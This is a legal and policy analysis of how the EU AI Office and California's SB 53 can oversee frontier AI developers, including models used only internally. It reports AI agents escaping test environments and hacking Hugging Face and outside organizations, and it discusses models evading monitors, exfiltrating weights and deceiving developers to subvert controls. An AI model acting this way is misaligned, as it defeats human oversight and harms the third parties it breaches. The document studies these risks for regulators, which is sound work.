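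A very rich company might rather pay a fine than give the Commission access to its model. Many regulators can impose a penalty that grows every day until the company complies. It's unclear whether the Commission can, because Article 101 refers to a "periodic penalty payment" in the passage on setting amounts, but the sentence that grants the power mentions only fines. The Commission can still threaten to keep the model off the EU market, which would probably worry a company with many European customers more than a single fine.

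Providers have rights of their own. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists Article 94 as the provision on their procedural rights, and the implementing regulation sets out how a case that may end in a fine must run:

1. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings.
2. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can usually see the rest of the evidence without redactions, but not the Commission's internal papers.
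3. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
4. The Commission decides, taking into account how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts this period, but the total can't exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. A provider could therefore still be fined in the 2030s for a false answer it gave in 2026, if evidence emerges.

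### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on August 2, 2026, just after two serious incidents became public. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. An official said both companies had told the Commission before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

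The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv that the Commission used them to ask how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI and how they monitor models after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules.

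Virkkunen has since said that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't specify that outsiders must do it.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarized the Euronews article, the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. That decision alone wouldn't let the Office evaluate a model on the compliance ground, because Article 92 refers to information gathered through formal requests. Bot Mutiny also noted that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

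The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and how well people can monitor models. The Commission's description of the meeting doesn't mention an alert.

On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. All the companies had answered the August requests, and officials were still analyzing the replies.

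ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If she is right, fines for misleading answers won't bring every incident to light, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A negligent company might still be fined for poor monitoring, but the Commission would have to find out about the incident some other way.

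She described formal investigations as a possible next step. On November 16, the AI Office gave an update on its enforcement work to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents businesses, civil society and academics (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, the Commission did not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a provider of a general-purpose model.

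### Powers on paper and people to use them

Christoph ranks the EU's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. On paper, they are arguably the strongest in the four instruments. Employee-level access to a model is a better check than any document, and a fine of 3 percent of turnover far exceeds the penalties in the American laws. The main gap on paper is that the EU has no power to question a provider's staff or visit its premises about a model.

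The larger doubt is whether the AI Office has enough people. Christoph wrote in May that the unit responsible for models with systemic risk was small, and that even fewer independent evaluators were qualified to assess frontier models. He cited a Pour Demain report that found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office's workload has also grown, because it now supervises AI systems that providers build on their own models and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

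An evaluation would put a lot of strain on a small team. The team would have to decide what to test, write the access decision, set up a secure environment, attack the model and defend the findings against a company with better engineers and expensive lawyers. If it can only do this for one or two models at a time, most providers' reports will go untested, however broad its legal powers are.

The Commission replies that the AI Office has established "the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and Mätzler notes that his role includes supporting model testing. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's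 *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. The Office can also use outside experts when it needs more capacity.

These are sensible preparations, but they don't fully answer the objection. Most of the 60 panel members have academic jobs, so the Office can't treat them as 60 extra staff. The test environments were still under construction in September, a month after the powers took effect. The Commission could probably run an evaluation now if it had to, but running them routinely looks some way off.

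The Act allows the Office to evaluate systemic risk without first requesting documents, but Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information. Evaluators who have read a company's own test results will know better where to look, and a court may be more sympathetic to officials who asked first. But asking first delays testing. When Virkkunen spoke on November 9, eleven weeks after the first requests, officials were still reading the answers, and a developer can change a model substantially in less time than that.

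Defenders of the Commission can point to its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. By that standard, four months without a fine does not mean that enforcement has failed. But the platform team had a larger staff and years of experience from competition cases.

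Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until a company can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-time penalty. For general-purpose models, though, the Commission would have to finish an evaluation before it could demand specific steps to reduce a risk, unless the provider offered them first.

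## Whether the EU rules reach models a company never releases

The AI Office's powers apply to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the EU market. A company that never sells or shares a model can therefore argue that it is not that model's provider, and that the Office has no right to demand documents about it, test it or impose a fine. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question, because the Act is unclear about whether it covers internal models. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they mainly postponed deadlines and simplified procedures.

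### What the Act's wording supports

Several passages help the company. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, excludes a provider's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to anything the provider offers to others and don't affect people's rights.

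But recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission concluded, in a question-and-answer document that predates its guidelines, that the exclusion for internal processes doesn't apply to such models. Most frontier models are in that category, so the exclusion wouldn't cover them.

Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of these models, and it also applies before release. The two-week notification period can start during training or even earlier, because a developer has to reserve computing power in advance and so knows that it will cross the threshold. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

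However, the Commission describes these early duties as applying to models "intended for" the market, so Article 52 doesn't settle what happens to a model that a company never planned to release. Recital 114 has the same limitation, because it calls for appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle only from companies that already count as providers. In October 2026, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen defended the Act by pointing out that its rules cover the lifecycle of models, as عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported. Pistillo warns that although a company may have duties before it releases a covered model, this doesn't show that the Act covers a model with no release planned.

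In the European Commission's view, a company can place a model on the market without giving any outsider access to it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market, which the law firm Freshfields reproduces. They include offering the model through an API or a mobile app. The last example is using a model internally, if that use is essential to something the company provides to outsiders or if it affects people's rights in the EU.

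The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them, so they show companies what to expect.

### The case for covering internal models

Pistillo's most persuasive argument relies on the difference between a model and a system. An AI system is a model together with the parts that let people use it and let it act, such as an interface, tools and permissions. Under Article 3(11), a company can put a system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union." The argument then goes as follows:

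1. The company builds its model into a system, such as a coding agent.
2. It gives the agent to staff in the EU, which puts the system into service.
3. Recital 97 provides that when a company puts its own model into service inside its own system, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. The exclusion for purely internal processes doesn't apply, because the model has systemic risk.

The first step is usually easy to show, because a company that wants research done has little use for a bare model. The European Commission's service desk for the Act says an AI agent will typically count as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

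The argument also fits the Act's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems but not general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would regulate a company's narrower internal tools and leave out its most capable ones. The most capable models are often the ones a company does not release. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR report that found internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

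Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that using a model in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. Article 3(10) covers supplying a model for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity," even for free, and an EU regulation on deforestation defines a similar phrase to include use in the trader's own business. Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example, but the full example includes the conditions about essential services and people's rights, so it supports covering only some internal uses. He concedes that this broader reading would erase most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service."

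### The case against

The company's best reply comes from Article 2(1)(a), which sets out whom the Act covers. It lists providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. If lawmakers had wanted internal use to bring a model under the Act, they could have repeated the words about putting into service. Recital 97 also says that the notion of a model should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems."

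The company can also challenge the third step of Pistillo's argument, because it depends on recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital can't override an article. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects a broad exemption for research in recital 109. The company could argue that, by the same rule, recital 97 can't extend the model rules to conduct that Article 2 leaves out. He could answer that Article 2 doesn't settle what counts as placing a model on the market, and that recital 97 only explains that term. The outcome would probably depend on whether the Court thinks the recital goes further and expands the term.

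The company could raise a similar objection to the statement that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the "relevant" obligations. It could argue that no obligations are relevant to a model until someone places it on the market.

The research exemptions are of limited use to the company. Article 2(8) covers work on a model before anyone puts it to use, but not the use of a finished model to do research. A company could call months of daily use a test, and Pistillo accepts that nobody knows exactly which activities the exemption includes. But the longer staff depend on a model for ordinary work, the less convincing that claim becomes.

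Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company built and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development." Recital 25 contrasts such research with product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, REACH, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, he would exempt a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the failure, but not one that a company uses to make its AI chips run more efficiently or to improve its training pipeline.

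The analogy with chemicals is weak. Pistillo points out that some pure science is done on a huge scale, such as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that scientific research under the EU's data protection law includes technological development and privately funded research. A developer could therefore argue that its AI research is science too. It would still have to explain how a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks, was built for a "sole purpose."

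If staff in the EU use a frontier model as part of a system, the Commission has the better argument overall, because its reading fits both recital 97 and the Act's focus on the most capable models. But the articles are unclear enough that a company could reasonably challenge that reading in court.

### Models that are neither public nor purely internal

The easiest case is a model that the company later releases. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it publicly. Under today's rules, OpenAI's duties would have begun before those six months, during training at the latest. PPC Land quotes the guidelines as starting a model's lifecycle "at the start of the large pre-training run" and including the provider's later development work in the same lifecycle. So although internal models keep changing, a company can't fine-tune a covered model every day and then claim that the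 latest version is a new model outside the rules. It can, however, put off deciding whether to release a model and claim in the meantime that it never intended to.

A company can also share a model with only a few customers, as Anthropic did when it initially restricted Claude Mythos to vetted partners. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* discusses this restriction as a way of reducing risk. Under the Act, a company can place a model on the market without launching it publicly. If even one partner uses the model commercially in the EU, the company has probably placed it on the market.

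If an unreleased model runs part of a service that the company sells in Europe, the guidelines' example applies directly. The company would have to show that the model is not essential to the service, which would be hard for a model that answers customers' support requests but not for one that drafts internal newsletters.

A model that helps build a released model is harder to classify. Recital 110 of the Act mentions risks from models "training other models," so this use was known when the Act was drafted. The Commission could argue that writing the code for a commercial model is essential to providing that model. The company could reply that its engineers would have written the same code more slowly, but this reply gets weaker as the model does more of the work. If the company could no longer build its products on time without the model, calling it "essential" seems fair.

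### What the code of practice adds

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models on July 10, 2025. Independent experts wrote it, with nearly 1,000 organizations and individuals taking part in the drafting. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, and asks signatories to do the following:

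- Framework: write down how the company will assess and manage systemic risks.
- Model report: give the AI Office an account of the model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market.
- Acceptable risk: continue with a model's development, release or use only if its systemic risks are acceptable.
- Outside evaluation: have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to the company's own tests.
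- Incidents: report serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

The code's duty to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, companies may use the second exception often. The code is still stricter than the Act here, because recital 114 accepts either internal or independent external tests.

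The code gives signatories between two and fifteen days to send a first report of an incident, depending on the harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. If a model gets around a monitor during a test and harms nobody, the signatory probably doesn't have to report it as an incident, and it would appear in the model report, if anywhere.

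Pistillo collects the parts of the chapter that concern internal use. The model report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models." The chapter's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

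So a signatory can't ignore what its own staff do with a model that the Act covers, but the code doesn't decide which models the Act covers. The report is due before a model is placed on the market, so a company that never releases a model could claim that the deadline never arrives. Charnock and colleagues also found that the code is vague about internal models, so even a signatory that accepts the duty to report could satisfy it with a few general sentences.

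### Who signed, and what signing changes

Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and عرب 48 adds Microsoft. Meta refused to sign and was still the most prominent holdout among large developers when Christoph wrote in May 2026.

Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. It doesn't create new legal duties or exempt the company from existing ones. The Commission accepts the code as adequate for showing compliance, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Companies that don't sign have to explain why their own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation.

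Signing the code also has practical advantages. Christoph notes that the Commission promised signatories more trust, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to give more detail. The Commission can also count a company's commitments under the code in its favor when setting a fine. Until August 2026, the Commission treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

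Officials who trust signatories more could check them less, which would be a mistake if companies signed partly to avoid questions. But signatories also give officials more material. The AI Office can compare a model report with the company's framework, its incident reports and the findings of outside evaluators. If a company reports that another AI model will help develop its next version, the Office can check whether it was notified of that other model and, if not, ask the company why.

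To check whether a report is true, the Office still has to use its ordinary powers to demand the underlying test results or evaluate the model. A signatory could still object, as any other company could, that those powers don't extend to a model it never placed on the market. That might be embarrassing after it promised to manage the risks of its own use of such models.

### The example company under both readings

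Suppose the example company sells an older model to European customers and has a research office in Dublin, where staff use the unreleased model to write code. The unreleased model was trained with 2×10^26 operations, twenty times the EU's threshold.

If the Act covers internal use, the company should have notified the Commission when it learned that the training run would cross the threshold. It might argue that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities, but this would be awkward for a company that trusts the model with frontier research. The company would also have to test the model properly and assess its systemic risks, including loss of control of an autonomous model, so it couldn't dismiss the model's evasion of the company's monitors as an internal matter. The AI Office could demand the test logs and compare them with the company's claim that internal use poses no material risk.

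If the Act doesn't cover internal use, the company has no EU duty to notify anyone about the model, test it or keep documents on it. Officials could still question the company as the provider of its older model, but it could refuse to discuss the unreleased one. If it chose to answer a formal request anyway, the Commission could fine it for misleading answers.

The facts that matter most are these:

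- Location: if nobody in the EU uses the model, the company hasn't put a system into service "for own use in the Union," and the main argument for coverage fails. The company might achieve this simply by blocking the Dublin office's access.
- Products: if the code goes into a model or service that the company sells in Europe, the Commission can argue that the internal use is essential to it.
- Plans: if the company intends to release the model in the EU, its duties have already begun.

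A company's obligations would change little if it sent only the model's output to Dublin. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and Pistillo thinks this could include research produced by an internal system. But the provision concerns systems, and their heaviest duties apply to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. A tool for writing research code would normally fall outside that list, so the company would have little to report about it under the system rules, even if the tool could evade all of the company's monitoring.

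All of these facts are in the company's access logs, product plans and emails. The Commission may have to request these records before it can establish its right to ask about the model, and the company could challenge that first request.

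## California's SB 53: what must be reported and who may check it

SB 53 expressly covers models that a company uses internally and never releases, whereas the EU AI Act leaves open whether such models are covered. Every three months, or on another schedule they choose, the largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law doesn't expressly require any official to read the summary, and it doesn't empower anyone to demand the tests behind it.

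The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, receives the reports. Only the Attorney General, the state's chief law enforcement officer, can seek penalties in court.

### The four documents

The Act, which AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies as soon as a developer starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, so splitting the work into stages doesn't keep a developer below the threshold. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with no revenue is exempt from those duties, however much it has raised and however capable the model its staff use.

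A large frontier developer has to produce four documents:

- Frontier AI framework: the company publishes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
- Transparency report: the company publishes this when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.
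- Internal-use summary: the company sends this to the Office every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it sets itself and communicates in writing.
- Incident report: the company tells the Office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police.

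All four depend on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

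The framework must cover ten topics, several of which concern internal models. The company must describe how it secures the weights of unreleased models, how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally," and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

Only release to a third party triggers a transparency report, so an internal model never needs one. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as release. This exception is sensible because companies might otherwise avoid outside testers to avoid the paperwork.

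The threshold for reporting incidents is high, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, shows that late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold, so that the law covers more incidents like the summer's hackings by AI agents.

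The fourth kind of incident doesn't require anyone to get hurt. A company must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgment first. It has 15 days to report from when it "discovers" the incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* warns company lawyers that the Act doesn't define this term. The period could start when an engineer notices something strange or when managers conclude that it is a reportable incident.

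### Who has to read them

The framework and the transparency report are public, but SB 53 does not require any official to read them. The Office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from members of the public. From January 2027, it must also give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

For internal-use summaries, the Act only requires the Office to set up a confidential channel and limit access to staff with a specific need to know, not to review them. The same section expressly requires a review of incident reports, so it would be hard to argue that lawmakers meant to require one for the summaries too. The annual report doesn't have to cover the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

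The Office may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't list internal-use summaries among the reports it may share. So the Attorney General, who alone can punish a false summary, has no stated right to receive it from the Office. The Office could reasonably argue that nothing forbids sharing it and that a prosecutor checking for false statements has a specific need to know, though lawmakers could easily have included the summaries in the list.

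No law requires staff at the Office to read the summaries. They probably will, but an agency that also handles wildfires can easily put the work off. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports the Act's limited scope but warns that the summaries could become a formality if the Office doesn't analyze them and share what it learns.

### What officials cannot ask for

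If a summary leaves something out, the Office can ask the company about it, but the Act doesn't require the company to answer. The Act gives no one the power to demand documents, enter premises, question staff or test a model. It also doesn't let the Office return an incomplete report with a deadline, as the proposed federal rule would have allowed. The Attorney General can subpoena records under other state law, but needs a reason to investigate.

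The Act also doesn't expressly let the Office decide what a summary must contain. It expressly lets the Office write regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting rules as an acceptable substitute for California's. Those federal rules must be at least roughly as strict as California's, but they don't have to require companies to send reports to California. If the Office designated such rules, companies that opted into them could stop reporting incidents to the state.

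A company also doesn't have to notify the state that a model exists before releasing it. An internal-use summary would normally reveal that the company uses frontier models internally, but the Act doesn't require the summary to name the models or state how much computing power went into each. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Act's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which models and developers the definitions cover. Such updates could eventually help officials find unreported models, but the Department can only recommend them to the Legislature.

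Companies may redact the documents they publish if necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the Act doesn't name anyone who may look at it. According to the committee's analysis, SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

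The five-year duty applies only to information that a company cut from a published document. The Act therefore doesn't require a company to keep its internal-use summaries, which aren't published, or its raw test results, which usually don't appear in any published document. A company could delete its logs after writing the summary, unless its own framework or another law required it to keep them.

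### If a company makes no assessment

SB 53 requires covered companies to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally, this wording might allow a company that has made no assessment to comply by sending nothing.

The Attorney General could challenge that reading. The framework must describe how the company approaches "assessing and managing" catastrophic risk from internal use, which implies that it makes some assessments. The Act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include giving the government timely and accurate information. A large developer that used a frontier model every day and never assessed it would have trouble convincing a judge that it was following the law in good faith.

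A company could much more easily assess rarely or narrowly. Its framework might call for an assessment once a year, or only after a model passes a capability threshold, which the Act lets the company choose. If no model passed the threshold, the company could follow its framework perfectly and have nothing to send.

A company can also replace the three-month interval with any "reasonable" one without the Office's approval. If a company chose to report once a year, the Office could object, but settling whether a year was reasonable would take a lawsuit by the Attorney General. Between annual reports, the company could start and stop using a model internally without releasing it.

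The Act doesn't specify what belongs in the summary either. Transparency reports must cover the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, but the Act requires only "a summary" for internal use, so a company could plausibly argue that two paragraphs are enough.

### False and misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban could cover a blog post or an executive's interview, because it isn't limited to official filings.

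The Act makes an exception for a statement that was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances." This doesn't protect a company whose executives sincerely believed that a model was safe but ignored obvious evidence that it wasn't, or one that made a reasonable-looking statement it knew was false. The Attorney General therefore doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie, whereas a federal prosecutor would under 18 U.S.C. 1001. The Act doesn't specify whether the company has to prove that the exception applies or the Attorney General has to prove that it doesn't.

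As in the EU, a true statement can still mislead. For example, a summary might report that staff detected no harmful evasions but omit that nobody looked for them.

The committee lists the good-faith exception among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The exception protects honest mistakes, which matters because competent evaluators often disagree about how dangerous a model is. Without it, companies might have lawyers remove every judgment from their reports, and officials would learn less.

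The Act's section on penalties covers only large frontier developers, although a smaller one also breaks the law if it lies about catastrophic risk or hides a critical safety incident. This is an odd gap, because a lab that uses its models only internally may have too little revenue to count as large. Other laws, such as those against fraud, might still apply.

The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million, a tenth of the maximum in an earlier version of the bill. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company repeats a false claim in four summaries, the Attorney General could presumably seek four penalties, while the company would argue that it made one mistake. Neither the Office nor members of the public can sue for the penalty. The Act also doesn't empower anyone to order a company to change its safeguards or stop using a model.

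### A company's own promises

The Act requires a company to follow its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Before 2026, a developer that broke a published safety policy mainly risked embarrassment. Now, if a company commits in its framework to testing its monitoring systems before each new internal use and then skips a test, it has broken California law.

This works best when promises are specific. The Attorney General can check a promise such as "We will test every internal model for monitoring evasion each quarter", but can hardly check "We take appropriate steps to manage internal risks". The Act thus gives companies a reason to write vaguely, although a very vague framework may attract criticism from customers, researchers and journalists.

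Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that later proposed a federal disclosure mandate, made a stronger version of this criticism in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that nothing stops a company from publishing a framework under which it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis supports this reading, since it describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage such risks.

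A company probably could not comply with SB 53 by publishing a statement that it is indifferent to catastrophic risks. The Act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," and a company can face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant one. The Attorney General could argue that a statement of indifference contains no such protocols. That argument would not work against a company with weak protocols, because it would still have a framework and the Act sets no standard for deciding that protocols are too weak.

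ARI also pointed out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. The company has to justify the change, but no official has to approve the justification. The company has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could also break a commitment and then claim that it had already amended the framework internally. The Attorney General would need dated drafts and emails to disprove that claim.

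### Whistleblowers in place of inspectors

Since the Act doesn't let officials inspect a company, they depend heavily on employees to tell them when a report is wrong. The Act protects "covered employees," whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These protections apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

A covered employee can take information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the internal-use summaries, isn't among the listed recipients, so an employee who reports a false summary to that office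 may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The protections are fairly strong for employees who qualify. If an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can block the punishment while the case continues and can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

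Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel where employees can report concerns anonymously, send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. The company doesn't have to show a complaint to an executive accused in it. These records could matter in court, because a company would have trouble claiming good faith if its directors had already received a warning that its reports were wrong.

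The whistleblower protections don't cover many people who might notice a problem. Late amendments removed contractors, so the committee warned that outside auditors and red-teamers would be unprotected. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized these changes for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Excluding outside testers is especially hard to justify for internal models, since those testers may be the only people outside the company who ever use the models.

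The general law, Labor Code section 1102.5, still protects employees in other jobs who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. That includes a violation of SB 53, so an ordinary software engineer could report that the company had broken its own framework. The engineer's position is weaker if the model seems dangerous but the company hasn't broken any rule. The new chapter mainly adds protection for warnings about legal but dangerous conduct. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that existing law already covered AI and that a special regime would cause confusion, but their argument doesn't really address this added protection.

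Even a well-protected whistleblower can't report the results of tests that the company never ran. An inspector could run those tests, and would also visit companies where employees are too loyal to report a problem or haven't noticed it yet.

### The case for the design

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow it, according to his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

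The experts drew on the history of tobacco companies, which concealed their own research showing that smoking caused cancer. AI developers likewise know more about their models than anyone else. If they have to disclose their risk assessments, lawmakers can base regulation on evidence.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues for California's law on the grounds that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. If companies design their own safeguards but must disclose the evidence, the state can learn what works before it decides what to require.

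Anthropic supported SB 53 because of competition. In its letter to the Legislature, it warned that companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with rivals. A law that binds all of them reduces that pressure. Anthropic also praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and said they preferred federal rules, according to the San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025).

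These are good reasons to require reports, but they depend on someone checking the reports. The expert report, in a passage that ARI quotes, warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification of companies' claims. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits before passing SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the "trust but verify" approach as one that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. That description fits the experts' proposal better than the Act, which relies heavily on trust and provides for little verification. Anthropic's argument also depends on verification, because a company that suspects its rivals of filing empty summaries still has a reason to cut corners.

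ARI concluded that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, and that the state would probably catch only egregious cases. It quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener thought in February 2026 that the Act would make a good national standard, though he also thought it was too early to judge its effects.

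The business groups, by contrast, thought the Act demanded too much. They called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the Office. They also objected to a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to fix violations before any penalty, which the final Act doesn't provide. The risk of theft is a fair reason to protect the summaries, but not to deny officials who already hold them the power to ask about them.

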